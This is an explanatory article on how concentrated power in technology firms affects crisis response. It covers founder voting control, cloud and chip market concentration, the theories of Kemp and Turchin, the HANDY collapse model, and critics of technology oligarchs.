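# Concentrated power in technology firms and how societies respond to crises

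## What concentrated power and crisis response mean

A few technology companies own much of the computing, communication and artificial intelligence (AI) that governments, hospitals and households depend on, and founders personally control several of these companies. Scholars disagree about how this affects a society's ability to get through a pandemic, war, financial crash or large cyberattack. Some argue that concentrated wealth and influence make such shocks more likely and recovery harder, while others argue that large firms supply speed, money and skill that governments lack.

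Suppose an outage halts ambulance dispatch in a mid-sized country. The dispatch software runs on one company's cloud, which is a set of computers the company owns and rents out over the internet. The outage has also taken down the systems of thousands of banks, shops and newspapers that use the same cloud. The health ministry asks the company to restore ambulance dispatch first. The ministry has legal authority over the ambulances, but the company's unelected managers decide which customers their engineers restore first. The managers may well agree within minutes, and their engineers are probably better than any the ministry could hire, but the ministry has no other cloud it could use that afternoon.

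### Economic, political and infrastructural power

The political scientist Robert Dahl proposed in 1957 that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. Dahl distinguished A's resources from the means A uses to apply them, because money or data has no effect on B unless it is used. The economist John Harsanyi added what A gives up to influence B and what B loses by refusing.

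Economic power comes from money, which lets a firm hire the best engineers, buy a competitor or take its investment elsewhere. Political power is influence over laws, budgets and officials, which people gain by holding office, lobbying, funding campaigns or shaping public argument. Infrastructural power comes from owning systems others cannot do without, such as satellites, cloud services and platforms. Harsanyi's addition matters most for this third kind, because the health ministry could refuse the cloud company's terms, but people would then go hours without ambulances. The company holds that power even if its managers never wanted it and never threaten anyone.

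Power concentration here means that fewer people or organisations hold a growing share of the ability to make or block important decisions, whether through wealth, political influence or control of something others depend on. One kind of power can lead to another, as when profits pay for lobbyists who win laws that protect those profits. Political scientists speak of oligarchy when a few people turn great wealth into decisive political influence. But wealth doesn't always bring other kinds of power, and a company can have power without great wealth. A supermarket chain may be enormously rich and easy to replace, while a modest supplier of one component may be a single point of failure, meaning that everything that depends on it stops if it breaks down or withdraws. The ambulance case also involves correlated failure, in which many users fail at the same time because they rely on the same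 supplier.

Company law partly determines how few people can control a technology firm. When every share carries one vote, voting power matches ownership. Many technology companies instead issue two classes of share, and the founders keep the class with more votes, commonly ten per share. If a founder holds 10 of a company's 100 shares with ten votes each, and outside investors hold the other 90 with one vote each, the founder has 100 of the 190 votes, or 53%. In general, a founder who owns a fraction *f* of the shares, with *k* votes on each, has *kf* / (*kf* + 1 − *f*) of the votes. This is a majority when *f* exceeds 1 / (*k* + 1), which is about 9% for ten-vote shares.

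Mark Zuckerberg at Meta, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin at Google's parent Alphabet, hold shares that carry ten votes each. If all other shares carry one vote, a founder who owns a tenth of a company through ten-vote shares has a majority of the votes. That majority elects the board, which appoints and dismisses the chief executive, so the other shareholders cannot remove the founder. Courts, regulators, lenders and staff still constrain founders. But in an emergency, the decision whether a firm serves, delays or withdraws may rest with one person, who can act quickly and whom shareholders cannot overrule.

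### The stages of a crisis and the measures of resilience

Crisis response has six stages: preventing a shock, detecting it, deciding what to do, mobilising people and equipment, recovering, and learning from what happened. In the ambulance case, prevention would have meant signing a contract with a second cloud provider years earlier. The company handles detection because it monitors the servers. The ministry and the company then decide separately, each about its own part, and only the company can mobilise the engineers. Both are involved in recovery. Learning requires finding out why the system failed, and the company holds the records.

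*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Achieving a goal takes a working loop of sensing, decision-making and intervention, and enough capacity to deal with obstacles. Each part can fail. Indicators can lag behind events, decision-makers can freeze, and help can come at the wrong time or go to the wrong place. The paper is about AI, but the loop closely matches the middle stages of a crisis. This matters for the ministry because, on this definition, a government can keep all its legal powers and still lose control if the sensors and the means of intervening belong to someone else who does not cooperate.

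*Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) adapts methods from resilience research to assess how well prepared a society is for the risks of advanced AI. It uses three measures. Vulnerability covers the structural and background conditions that make a society more susceptible to harm. Coping capacity covers the resources and systems that let it absorb a shock, respond and recover in the immediate aftermath. Adaptive capacity covers policies and other steps that reduce risk over the medium and long term, including lasting changes to institutions.

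The framework was built for countries. In *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience*, Simons, Saeri and colleagues (2026) apply it to companies that deploy AI agents (systems that plan and carry out tasks with software tools), asking what such a company adds to each measure or takes from it. The table sets examples from the two papers side by side, with cyberattack as the risk in the middle column.

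| Measure | What an assessor might count in a country | How a company might affect it |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | Reliance on digital services; tax revenue as a share of output; impartiality of public services | Wide reach of its products; customers' dependence on them; use in critical infrastructure |
| Coping capacity | Tracking of incidents; supply of security professionals; how fast users install fixes | Tools that alert users to a failure; support staff who help during one |
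| Adaptive capacity | Training of future specialists; security standards; public understanding of AI | Limits on use in critical settings; deliberate attacks on its own systems to find faults; open reports of failures |

A single company can therefore worsen one measure while improving another. The cloud firm in the ambulance case raises the country's vulnerability because it has so many customers there, but it also raises coping capacity because it employs people who can repair a broken network overnight. The framework doesn't determine which effect is larger. Coping and adapting can also conflict, as Gandhi and colleagues point out, since coping tends to preserve the existing system while adaptation may require changing it. A firm that restores service well after every outage may remove the pressure to find a second supplier.

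Neither paper offers a finished measurement tool. Gandhi and colleagues tried theirs on Australia as an exploratory exercise and did not attempt an overall score. Their main practical difficulty was the lack of a baseline. Without a defined ideal or comparable scores for other countries, they could not easily tell whether Australia's results were good enough. They found a useful public index for health emergencies but no cybersecurity index with usable detail, and they concede that vulnerability overlaps with coping capacity. Two of the paper's four authors contributed while working at GitHub and Microsoft, which does not discredit the measures but is relevant to a debate about such companies. Simons and colleagues tested the company version on Microsoft's public documents, which are fairly good evidence of what a firm offers but poor evidence of how it behaves in an outage. They also acknowledge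 the objection that talk of resilience can shift responsibility from those who create a risk to those who have to live with it.

### How concentrated the sector is

Concentration differs a good deal between layers of the technology sector and is most extreme in chip manufacturing. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes chips that other firms design, took a record 72.5% of the contract chipmaking market in the second quarter of 2026, according to figures from the market researcher TrendForce in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Evertiq's *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (2026), also citing TrendForce, puts Samsung second with 5.9% and China's SMIC third with 5.4%. Among designers of AI chips, Nvidia accounts for over 60% of total computing power, according to January 2026 estimates by the research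 group Epoch AI. Google and Amazon, which design chips for their own data centres, supply much of the rest.

Most of those chips go to five American companies: Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Together they owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to a later count by Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's share alone at about a quarter. All Chinese companies together held just over 5%, excluding smuggled chips and any computing they rent abroad. These estimates are based on company disclosures, analysts' reports and the chips' rated speeds, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* warns that they track ownership, not use.

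That distinction matters for frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models of their time. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of their computing power, OpenAI chiefly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic chiefly from Amazon and Google. Google therefore sells computing power to a competitor. The developers look less dominant than their fame suggests when measured by the computing power they use. Epoch AI also estimates that OpenAI used perhaps 10% to 15% of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the laboratories inside Google and Meta together probably used less than half, though Anthropic's and OpenAI's use was growing faster than the world total.

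The lead in data centres also passes between companies. Epoch AI found that since August 2024 the record for the largest single AI site has doubled every seven months, and that sites belonging to SpaceX, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta have each held it. This is a form of competition, but at a scale that hardly anyone else can afford.

For the cloud market there are nearly complete figures. Haranas (2026), in *Cloud Market Share Q3*, reports the shares that Synergy Research Group, a market research firm, calculated for the third quarter of 2026: Amazon 26%, Microsoft 19%, Google 16%, Oracle and Alibaba 4% each, SpaceX 3%, Anthropic, CoreWeave and Salesforce 2% each, and a dozen firms at around 1%. Economists condense such a list into the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squared market shares. A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, and ten equal firms score 1,000. Squaring makes a large firm count for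 far more than several small ones of the same combined size. For the cloud the sum runs:

26² + 19² + 16² + (2 × 4²) + 3² + (3 × 2²) + (12 × 1²) = 1,358

The remaining tenth of the market belongs to firms so small that they add at most about ten points. Under the 2023 United States merger guidelines, a market is highly concentrated above 1,800, so the worldwide cloud market is below that threshold. Chipmaking is far above it, since TSMC's share alone contributes 72.5², or about 5,260.

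The cloud market has also become slightly less concentrated lately. The three leaders' combined share rose from 61% to 63% over the two years to the third quarter of 2025, according to Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025), but a year later their rounded shares added up to 61%. Amazon lost share and Google gained it, which made the top three more equal in size, and newcomers such as SpaceX and Anthropic entered the top ten. Synergy's chief analyst, John Dinsdale, told Haranas that many newcomers will struggle to make a profit and that he expects consolidation.

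The index leaves out two things that matter in a crisis. It describes the choice a customer has before signing a contract, but not whether the health ministry can move its dispatch software to another cloud in an afternoon, which may be impossible even in a market of twenty equal firms. It also treats each market separately, although the largest companies operate in several. SpaceX's Starlink has more satellites than all competing satellite internet networks combined, and since buying xAI in 2026, SpaceX has also owned AI models, very large data centres and the social platform X. Google designs chips, runs a cloud, builds models and owns YouTube and the dominant search engine. Meta owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, where much of the world's population would look for news of a flood or pass on rumours about one.

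The companies look smaller when measured by revenue. No company's revenue reaches 1% of world output, according to *Extreme power concentration*, an article by 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that ranks global problems. Walmart's revenue of $680 billion is about 0.6% of a world economy of $110 trillion. Even that overstates Walmart's share, because revenue includes what it pays suppliers, while world output does not count the same goods twice. The largest technology firms make up a much bigger share of the stock market. Seven American firms (Nvidia, Apple, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Tesla) were worth $22 trillion, or 19% of the world total of $115 trillion, according to *Market Actors*, an analysis of competition in AI. Share prices reflect expected profits for decades to come, while output covers a single year, so investors evidently expect these firms to matter much more than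 they do now, though they could be wrong.

AI models are also hard to keep scarce. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, trail the best proprietary ones by months. A government that lost access to a leading model could fall back on a slightly older one if it had the chips to run it, but those chips come from the most concentrated layers of the stack.

There are four competing views on whether concentrated power leaves societies weaker or stronger in a crisis. The complexity scientist Peter Turchin and others trace breakdowns to inequality itself, particularly a "wealth pump" that steadily moves income and wealth from the majority to elites. Critics of the technology industry argue that its owners weaken the public institutions that would otherwise prepare for emergencies and hold private decision-makers to account. Some researchers who study advanced AI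 fear extreme power concentration, in which a very small group uses AI to make all the important decisions without effective checks. Defenders of large firms argue that their size lets them pay for the engineers, spare capacity and worldwide networks that governments need in an emergency but seldom have.

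## The case that inequality makes societies fragile

Luke Kemp and Peter Turchin both argue that inequality makes societies fragile, but they disagree about how the damage happens. Kemp, who studies existential risk at the University of Cambridge, set out his account in *Goliath's Curse* (2025). Turchin works with historians who turn the records of past states into databases, and his theory concerns rivalry among elites more than the conduct of rulers. A few technology founders with enormous power are therefore a clear danger on Kemp's account but a much less obvious one on Turchin's.

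### How Kemp explains collapse

Kemp begins by asking why states arose in some places and not in others. He points to "lootable resources", goods that people can easily see, steal and store. Wheat keeps for years and ripens in plain sight at a known season, so a tax collector knows what to take and when. People in Papua New Guinea took up farming at about the same time as people in Egypt, but they grew bananas, yams and taro, which spoil too quickly for a ruler to stockpile, and they never formed a state. Kemp told the podcast The Great Simplification that this is a counterexample to the common view that states arose because farming produced a surplus that needed managers.

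Kemp adds two more conditions. One is monopolised weapons, which a small group can keep to itself, as the first Near Eastern rulers did with bronze axes and swords. The other is "caged land", which people cannot easily leave, such as Egypt between the Nile and the Red Sea. Rulers have to bargain with people who can leave, but Kemp argues that when people are trapped, a small group with weapons and grain can build a dominance hierarchy, a ranking that those at the top enforce by violence. He calls a society made up of many such hierarchies (emperor over subject, master over slave, men over women) a Goliath, because it is huge, violent and easier to fell than it looks.

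The next step is extraction, Kemp's word for what elites take from workers, neighbours and nature. The gains are large at first. Rome's early conquests allowed the city to abolish taxes for its residents and give them free grain. Later conquests required longer supply lines and a larger army, and they created new enemies. At home, the rich bought influence and used it to get richer, while corruption drained the treasury and rich families fought over offices. Kemp calls this pattern "diminishing returns on extraction". The benefits shrink as the costs grow, which leaves the state with fewer and fewer reserves.

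Risk analysts divide a risk into four parts, which Kemp illustrates with a tsunami. The wave is the hazard, weak sea defences are the vulnerability, living on the coast is the exposure, and whether people run is the response. He thinks writers on collapse pay too much attention to the hazard. In an interview for Mongabay's *To save humanity and nature we must tackle wealth inequality* (2025), he points out that a severe drought struck the Maya during their collapse, but some areas had the drought without collapsing, others collapsed before it came, and earlier generations had survived droughts nearly as bad. Something other than rainfall must have changed, and Kemp suggests it was inequality, which he thinks made these societies more vulnerable and their rulers slower to respond.

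Wismayer's *Humanity's Endgame* describes one of Kemp's main examples, Çatalhöyük, a settlement founded about 9,000 years ago in what is now Turkey. For roughly a thousand years, its houses were similar in size, and men and women ate the same food and did the same work. House sizes then began to diverge. Economists estimate that the Gini index of inequality doubled within three centuries, and a few centuries later the inhabitants had gone. The order of events fits Kemp's argument, but house sizes are an indirect measure of wealth, and people may leave a town for many reasons.

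*Cursed by inequality* (2025), the Fairness Foundation's synopsis of a lecture by Kemp, reports that inequality in 28 pre-modern states averaged 77% of the theoretical maximum, at which elites take everything beyond what the rest need to survive. Kemp cites the figure to show how extractive these states were. But if most of them were that close to the maximum, the level of inequality can't explain why one fell and its neighbour lasted. His case therefore depends on inequality rising before each fall. This is difficult to measure, and he acknowledges that most historical datasets use wages because records of wealth are so scarce.

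Kemp has also compiled Moros, a dataset of several hundred states. In it, a state's risk of ending rises for about its first 200 years and then stays high. Growing extraction would produce that pattern, but so would growing debts, more enemies or laws that nobody can repeal.

### Technology firms and citizens' juries

Kemp calls large organisations that help to create catastrophic risks and profit from them "agents of doom". He lists arms manufacturers, fossil fuel companies and big technology firms. He told Mongabay that very few actors produce the gravest threats. The United States and Russia, he said, hold 85% of nuclear weapons, and only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind build frontier AI. His count of AI developers leaves out xAI and Meta, though adding them would hardly change his point.

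He also sees the old ingredients of a Goliath in the technology industry. Data is a lootable resource because companies can collect it from people who have little choice, store it indefinitely and use it to influence them. Surveillance cages people as rivers and deserts once did. He says AI developers take the public's data without paying and rely on moderators in Kenya who earn one to three dollars an hour. Although these firms compete, he expects them to unite against regulation, as rival oil companies did over climate policy and as the chemical makers 3M and DuPont did over PFAS, a family of long-lasting industrial chemicals.

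This argument explains where new dangers come from better than it explains how well a society copes with them. If three companies produce a hazard, they could also stop producing it, which is a good reason to watch them closely. That doesn't show that they leave a country worse prepared for a flood. Kemp's clearest cases of firms hiding what they knew come from oil and chemicals, and he extends them to technology by analogy. Nate Hagens, who hosts The Great Simplification, objected that customers share the responsibility, and that if Exxon and Shell vanished tomorrow the result would itself be a collapse. Kemp answered that nobody was asking for that, only for a gradual change, which the oil companies had done their best to prevent. Both points could apply to cloud computing, where dependence on the providers makes a sudden break dangerous and gives their owners a reason to prolong that dependence.

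Kemp's remedy is more democracy, and he gives three reasons it would help in a crisis. First, oligarchs can shield themselves from a coming disaster and have the most to lose from reform, so they put off acting. Second, oligarchs are alike, and his earlier work in forecasting persuaded him that large, varied groups who exchange information and change their minds make better judgements than small, uniform ones. Third, high office attracts people who crave status and tends to make those who hold it less empathetic. Citizens' juries, chosen by lottery and briefed by experts, would avoid much of this because members serve for a short time and decide one question.

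Kemp would put such juries alongside company boards and require both to approve major decisions. He argues that a jury at Exxon in the 1980s would never have agreed to bury the company's own climate research. Nor, he argues, would a jury have agreed to the first atomic test in 1945, before which physicists had discussed a remote chance of igniting the atmosphere. Nobody can check what either jury would have decided. Kemp also cites studies of ancient and modern disasters in which more inclusive societies fared better, though in one of the largest studies, state capacity mattered as well as democracy.

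Juries are too slow for some stages of a crisis. A jury could sensibly decide whether a health ministry should run its ambulance dispatch on a single company's cloud, but not which servers the engineers should restart first during an outage.

### Turchin's structural-demographic theory

Turchin developed the sociologist Jack Goldstone's theory that a society's stability depends on the general population, the elites and the state. *Flattening the curve on societal crisis* (Hoyer, Francois and colleagues, 2026), a policy paper that Turchin co-wrote, describes how a modest degree of inequality can set off a long decline. People with money and connections use them to get more, for instance by lobbying for lower taxes on valuable assets. Their children start from a better position and do the same. Over some decades this process, called the wealth pump, opens a wide gap between elites and everyone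 else.

The majority then suffer what Turchin calls popular immiseration. He tracks it with the relative wage, a labourer's pay divided by economic output per person. If pay rises by 10% while output per person rises by 50%, the relative wage falls by 27% (1.1 / 1.5 = 0.73), although workers can buy slightly more. So Turchin's "immiseration" can mean that pay grows more slowly than output per person, as well as that workers get poorer.

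The pump also produces more elites. Some people grow rich, and others try harder to join them because the penalty for being outside the elite has grown. But the number of top offices hardly changes. If 1,200 people compete for 1,000 positions, 200 are disappointed. Doubling the competitors to 2,400 leaves 1,400 disappointed, seven times as many. Turchin calls this elite overproduction. It is dangerous because those who lose have education, money and followers, and can lead people who are angry but scattered. Kemp gives the example of imperial China, where men who had failed the civil service examinations led several rebellions.

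As elites fight over wealth and power, they weaken the government's institutions and finances. A government with large debts and little public trust struggles to pay for relief, keep order or settle disputes between factions.

Turchin combines the three pressures in a political stress index, which he set out at length in his book *Ages of Discord* (2016):

political stress = mass mobilisation potential × elite mobilisation potential × state fiscal distress

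Mass mobilisation potential rises when relative wages fall and when more of the population is young and lives in cities. Elite mobilisation potential rises with the number of elites competing for each position. State fiscal distress combines public debt, as a share of output, with distrust of the government. The index multiplies these three factors, so if each rises by half, it becomes 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 3.375 times as large. If the first two rise by half but the government halves its fiscal distress, the index becomes 1.5 × 1.5 × 0.5 = 1.125 times as large, an increase of only 12.5%. A solvent and trusted government can therefore offset much of the pressure from popular anger and competition among elites.

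Turchin's decision to multiply the factors strongly affects the index. If he had averaged them, raising each by half would have raised the index by only half. Multiplying assumes that the pressures reinforce each other, so that poor and angry people are far more dangerous when ambitious leaders are available and the state is broke. That is plausible, but the formula does not test it. The index also has no fixed danger level, and it measures pressure without predicting which event will trigger turmoil. Debt and distrust can result from turmoil as easily as they cause it, so the general worry about reverse causation applies here too.

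Hoyer and colleagues use the United States around 1900 to show how a society might escape a crisis. Relative wages had fallen, the number of millionaires had risen sharply, and the authorities had sent troops against strikers. Then some of the richest industrialists, including J. P. Morgan and John D. Rockefeller, joined President Theodore Roosevelt in backing safer workplaces, wage guarantees and recognition of collective bargaining. The federal government later raised much more revenue and took on new duties, particularly under Franklin Roosevelt in the 1930s. Such escapes were rare among the crises in the group's database, and this one required the rich to accept some loss of wealth and privilege.

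### Where Kemp and Turchin differ

Kemp accepts most of Turchin's theory for the later empires and adds corruption, costly conquest, exhausted soils and mines, and poor decisions by oligarchs as further causes. He prefers a simpler explanation for the earliest towns. Their rulers had no writing for propaganda and no bureaucracy, and people who still disliked being dominated rebelled or left.

The two men disagree more seriously about elites. Turchin thinks the danger comes from a divided elite with too many members. Kemp told The Great Simplification that this puts too much weight on rivalry, because elites also cooperate when that lets them extract more. A small, united and secure oligarchy would have a low elite mobilisation potential in Turchin's index. Kemp would consider it close to the worst case, since nobody could correct its mistakes. Hoyer and colleagues partly concede Kemp's point,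 noting that the cohesion that lets elites agree on reform also helps them suppress dissent.

They disagree about remedies too. Turchin and his co-authors want a larger and better-funded state, supported by far-sighted members of the elite. Kemp regards states as Goliaths themselves. He told the Fairness Foundation's audience that reforms led by elites had been partial and had only delayed collapse, and that lasting change needs pressure from below. He also doubts that collapse was always a disaster for ordinary people. After the western Roman Empire fell, he says, people in much of its territory grew taller and had healthier teeth and bones. He expects a modern collapse to be more harmful, because people now depend on global industry and have nowhere else to go.

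Turchin's index would capture only some of what worries critics of technology companies. It would reflect lower relative wages, more newly rich people seeking office, and a shortage of tax revenue. But a founder whom shareholders cannot remove, or a satellite network that an army cannot replace, would not directly affect any of these three factors.

### The HANDY model

Motesharrei, Rivas and Kalnay (2014), in *Human and nature dynamics (HANDY)*, put a related argument into equations. They started from the predator–prey model, in which wolves multiply while rabbits are plentiful and starve after eating too many. In HANDY, people are the predators and nature is the prey. The model adds two things that wolves lack, a store of wealth and an elite that takes a larger share of it. Let *C* be the number of commoners, *E* the number of elites, *N* the stock of natural resources and *W* the stored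 wealth, with a prime for the yearly change in each. The four equations are:

- Commoners: *C*′ = *b*₁*C* − *d*₁*C*
- Elites: *E*′ = *b*₂*E* − *d*₂*E*
- Nature: *N*′ = *gN*(*M* − *N*) − *kCN*
- Wealth: *W*′ = *kCN* − *r*(*sC* + *qsE*)

The first two equations are births minus deaths. In the third, nature regrows at a speed set by *g* towards a maximum *M*, while each commoner's work depletes it at a rate *k*. In the fourth, whatever the commoners extract becomes wealth, and elites extract nothing. Each commoner receives a subsistence wage *s*, and each member of the elite receives *q* times as much. The ration *r* is 1 until the stores of wealth drop below a threshold, and then it falls in proportion to them. The threshold rises with the number of people, with each member of the elite counted as *q* commoners.

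Death rates depend on how much people consume. In the standard settings, births add 3% to each class every year, while deaths remove 1% when everyone has enough and 7% when nothing is left. If *q* is 100 and the ration falls to one half, commoners get half of what they need, their death rate rises to 4%, and their numbers shrink by 1% a year. Elites still get 50 times the subsistence wage, so their death rate stays at 1% and their numbers grow by 2% a year. They do not begin to starve until the ration falls below one hundredth.

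In the model, unequal consumption can destroy a society while resources remain. One run sets *k* at the rate that supports the largest possible population, about 75,000 commoners if there is no elite. It then adds an elite of a thousandth of one person to 100 commoners, which the equations allow. For about 500 years the results look the same as in a society without elites. But the elite grows by 2% a year, reaching about 20 people by year 500 and about 1,000 by year 700, and 1,000 elites consume as much as 100,000 commoners. The stores run down and the commoners die out. The elites then die out too because nobody is left to produce anything, and nature recovers completely.

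Motesharrei and his co-authors call this a collapse from lack of labour and suggest the Maya as a possible case. They add that because elites feel the famine last, elites can carry on as usual and point to centuries of apparent stability as a reason to change nothing. This resembles Kemp's argument about oligarchs, but it is their interpretation of the model, because the equations don't include decisions.

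In the model, a society can collapse without inequality. One with no elites dies out if each worker depletes nature at 5.5 times the best rate. In *The HANDY model with non-renewable resources and societal effects*, Badoual, Grammaticos and colleagues (2026) removed the classes and found that lasting damage to nature always led the population to collapse, while reversible damage often did not.

The authors' condition for a stable unequal society shows how much the result owes to their assumptions. With a famine death rate of 7%, it comes to

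*q* = (7% − *b*₂) / (7% − *b*₁)

If both classes have the same birth rate, the right-hand side equals 1, so the two classes can persist together only if they consume equally. An elite that consumed just 1% more than everyone else would make stability impossible, though the society would fail more slowly than if the elite consumed a hundred times more. To get a stable society with *q* at 10, the authors had to set the birth rate at 6.5% for commoners and 2% for elites. Commoners in that society live on a twelfth of the subsistence wage and die at 6.5% a year, which implies an average life of about 15 years.

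The model makes inequality fatal largely because better-fed elites keep multiplying and their children never become commoners. Akhavan and Yorke, in *Population collapse in Elite-dominated societies* (2019), studied what causes the collapse and generalised the model. Badoual and colleagues report that when Akhavan and Yorke let some elites become commoners, society could sometimes survive. Real elites do lose their fortunes, and in most rich countries they don't grow by having more surviving children than the poor. In Turchin's account, elites multiply mainly because more people get rich or try to, a different mechanism that needs separate evidence.

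HANDY also does not represent Kemp's central claim, that unequal societies succumb to shocks they would once have survived. The original model contains no shocks. When Patry and colleagues added random disasters, wars and migrations in *Modeling the effects of natural disasters, wars, and migrations* (2024), small disturbances had little effect on the society's final outcome.

Motesharrei and colleagues describe their runs as thought experiments and admit that holding *q* constant is a limitation. A model of this kind can show that an idea is coherent and that a society may look healthy for centuries while heading for collapse, but it can't show that any real society meets its conditions. The paper also cites Easter Island as a place where people exhausted nature and died out, but according to Badoual and colleagues, later research has disproved that story.

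### Unequal wealth and unaccountable power

Kemp, Turchin and the HANDY paper all use the word inequality, but their arguments combine differences in wealth or consumption with power that nobody can check. Differences in wealth or consumption lead to falling relative wages, competition for elite positions and the famine in HANDY, while unchecked power leads to suppressed research and delayed responses. The wealth pump needs both, because the rich have to buy influence over the rules before the rules can bring them more money.

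A society can have concentrated power without great economic inequality, and the reverse. The Soviet Union had fairly equal incomes, but its leaders said nothing in public about the Chernobyl nuclear accident for more than two days. A country may also have very rich people whom its courts and tax authorities can overrule. There, the competition for position that Turchin describes could continue, but Kemp's worry about unchecked decisions would apply less. Evidence that unequal countries do badly in disasters would not by itself show whether economic inequality or concentrated power was responsible.

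Kemp told the Fairness Foundation's audience that economic, political, military and informational power each spill over into the others, so a society has to level all four. This is why he wants both a $10 million limit on personal wealth and citizens' juries. His claim is reasonable as a tendency, and the political influence of technology owners is an obvious test of it, but it doesn't settle which kind of power a government should tackle first.

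The founder who holds a tenth of a technology company's shares, with ten votes each, has 53% of the votes. Kemp's wealth cap would force the founder to sell almost all of those shares and lose the votes with them. Giving every share one vote would cut the founder's voting power to 10% but leave the fortune largely intact. This voting reform should help on Kemp's account of bad decisions, because other shareholders could then overrule the founder. Turchin's theory gives little reason to expect much from the reform, because it would not change wages, the number of rivals for high office or the public finances. Neither measure would make the health ministry less dependent on the company's cloud if the company ran the ambulance dispatch.

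## The case that technology owners weaken public institutions

Some critics make a narrower claim than Kemp or Turchin. They argue that the people who control dominant technology firms do damage that other rich people can't, because governments and voters use these firms' systems every day. They also think much of this damage falls on the institutions that handle emergencies.

### Cohen's theory of technology oligarchs

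The Georgetown law professor Julie Cohen makes the fullest version of this case in *Oligarchy, State, and Cryptopia* (2025). She starts from the political scientist Jeffrey Winters's definition of oligarchs as people with enough wealth to defend or enlarge their fortune and social position. Capitalists affect politics through economic uses of their resources, as when a factory owner moves production to a cheaper region. Oligarchs use their resources politically, for example to fund a campaign to abolish inheritance tax, and this in turn affects the economy.

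Winters describes four types of oligarchy, which differ mainly in who uses force and how far the law restrains the rich. Warlords fight for themselves. Ruling oligarchs govern together through institutions they control. In a sultanistic oligarchy, one strongman protects the other oligarchs' fortunes, as Suharto did in Indonesia. Civil oligarchs give up force, let the courts protect their property and concentrate on avoiding tax. In 2011 Winters placed the United States near the civil type.

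Cohen argues that technology owners fit none of the four types of oligarch. Like civil oligarchs, they file company reports, pay some tax and keep no armies. Inside their firms, however, many rule alone, often through shares with extra votes. Unlike the industrial magnates of the nineteenth century, they also control computing and communication systems across much of the world, as well as detailed data on their users.

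Shares with extra votes let founders raise money from investors without the oversight that normally comes with it. American law also protects founders. Executives are seldom held personally responsible for their companies' civil violations, and a statute shields platforms from most claims over what users post. In a rare exception, a 2019 order required Mark Zuckerberg to certify Facebook's privacy compliance every quarter. Four years later the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, alleged that the company had repeatedly violated the order.

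Cohen's most distinctive claim is that technology oligarchs want to rebuild the state in a form they can direct. Ordinary firms will often settle for regulation they can tolerate, because they value stability. The main evidence for Cohen's claim is the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting body that Elon Musk led early in President Trump's second term. In 2025 its staff dismissed officials, ended programmes and gained top-level access to the systems that authorise federal payments and process citizens' data. Cohen doesn't think the oligarchs want to abolish the state, which is one of their best customers.

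Cohen calls this account speculative, and it rests on legal analysis and press reports. The argument is strongest where one person has both founder control and infrastructural power, as Musk does at SpaceX. These are separate problems. Hired managers run Amazon and Microsoft, the two largest cloud companies, and no founder has a majority of the votes at either, but a ministry that rents cloud services from them is just as dependent.

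### Kurz and Krugman on monopoly and inequality

The Stanford economist Mordecai Kurz puts less weight on the owners' personalities. His *How Capitalism Became a Threat to Democracy* (2024) argues that since the 1980s one or a few technologically dominant firms have monopolised each sector of the American economy, and that lasting market power brings political power. His 2026 book, *Private Power and Democracy's Decline*, develops the argument. Its central step, according to Penguin Shop's page, is that competition over technology does not remove market power. A rival who wins with a better technology may become the next monopolist, whereas economists usually expect high profits to attract rivals until prices fall. In New Money Review's *We have to choose between free market capitalism and democracy* (2026), Kurz says that twentieth-century antitrust law cannot deal with this kind of market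 power and that governments should tax monopoly profits.

The race to build AI data centres looks much as Kurz would expect, since the lead keeps shifting among a few very large firms. The cloud market fits less well because it falls below the American threshold for high concentration.

In *AI in an Age of Oligarchy* (2026), the economist and Nobel laureate Paul Krugman argues that AI will do more harm because it has arrived in a country where a few billionaires already have enormous wealth and influence. If it had arrived in the 1950s or 1960s, he says, steeply progressive taxes and strong antitrust policy would probably have contained the damage. In Kemp's terms, AI is the hazard and oligarchy is the vulnerability. Krugman acknowledges that AI might provoke a backlash that weakens the oligarchy.

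This is a thought experiment, but AT&T in mid-century America is a real comparison. The company had a near-monopoly on telephones and was as hard to replace as any cloud provider is today, yet in 1956 the government made it license its existing patents, mostly free of charge. If Krugman is right, the size of the firms matters less than their owners' influence over politics.

### Five ways the damage could reach crisis response

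Money in politics mainly harms crisis prevention. A rule that requires a backup supplier or spare capacity costs firms money now, but its benefits appear only in an emergency that may be years away, so few voters notice if legislators drop it. The economist Wim Naudé (2025) reports in *Good-for-Nothing Entrepreneurs* that Meta, Alphabet, Microsoft, ByteDance, X and Snap together spent $61.5 million lobbying the federal government in 2024, nearly 13% more than in 2023. They employed almost 300 lobbyists, about one for every two members of Congress. He also reports that Silicon Valley put more than $394 million into that year's presidential election.

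These sums measure effort and are weak evidence of what it achieved. Naudé also cites an estimate that the 400 richest Americans each have about 22,000 times the political power of an average person in the bottom 90%. But Winters and Benjamin Page derived that 2009 estimate from differences in wealth, so it assumes the link between money and power that the critics need to prove.

Governments depend on the firms' investment, so a government that hopes to attract a data centre has a reason to go easy on the company that might build it. Political scientists call this the structural power of business. It works without lobbying because officials anticipate what investors will do. Cohen adds that states depend on the firms' services, from surveillance tools to office software, which leads to private bargaining and lenient enforcement. In the ambulance case, a minister might hesitate to order the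 company to put dispatch first, for fear of losing its next investment.

Technology companies also need governments. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argues in *Artificial Power* (2025) that AI firms seek subsidies and steady public contracts to reduce their risks, while presenting regulation as a barrier to innovation. Naudé reports that the five largest American defence contracts with Silicon Valley firms between 2019 and 2022 were worth at least $53 billion. A customer that large has leverage over its suppliers if it can buy elsewhere. But much military work is secret, so outsiders find it harder to learn from failures.

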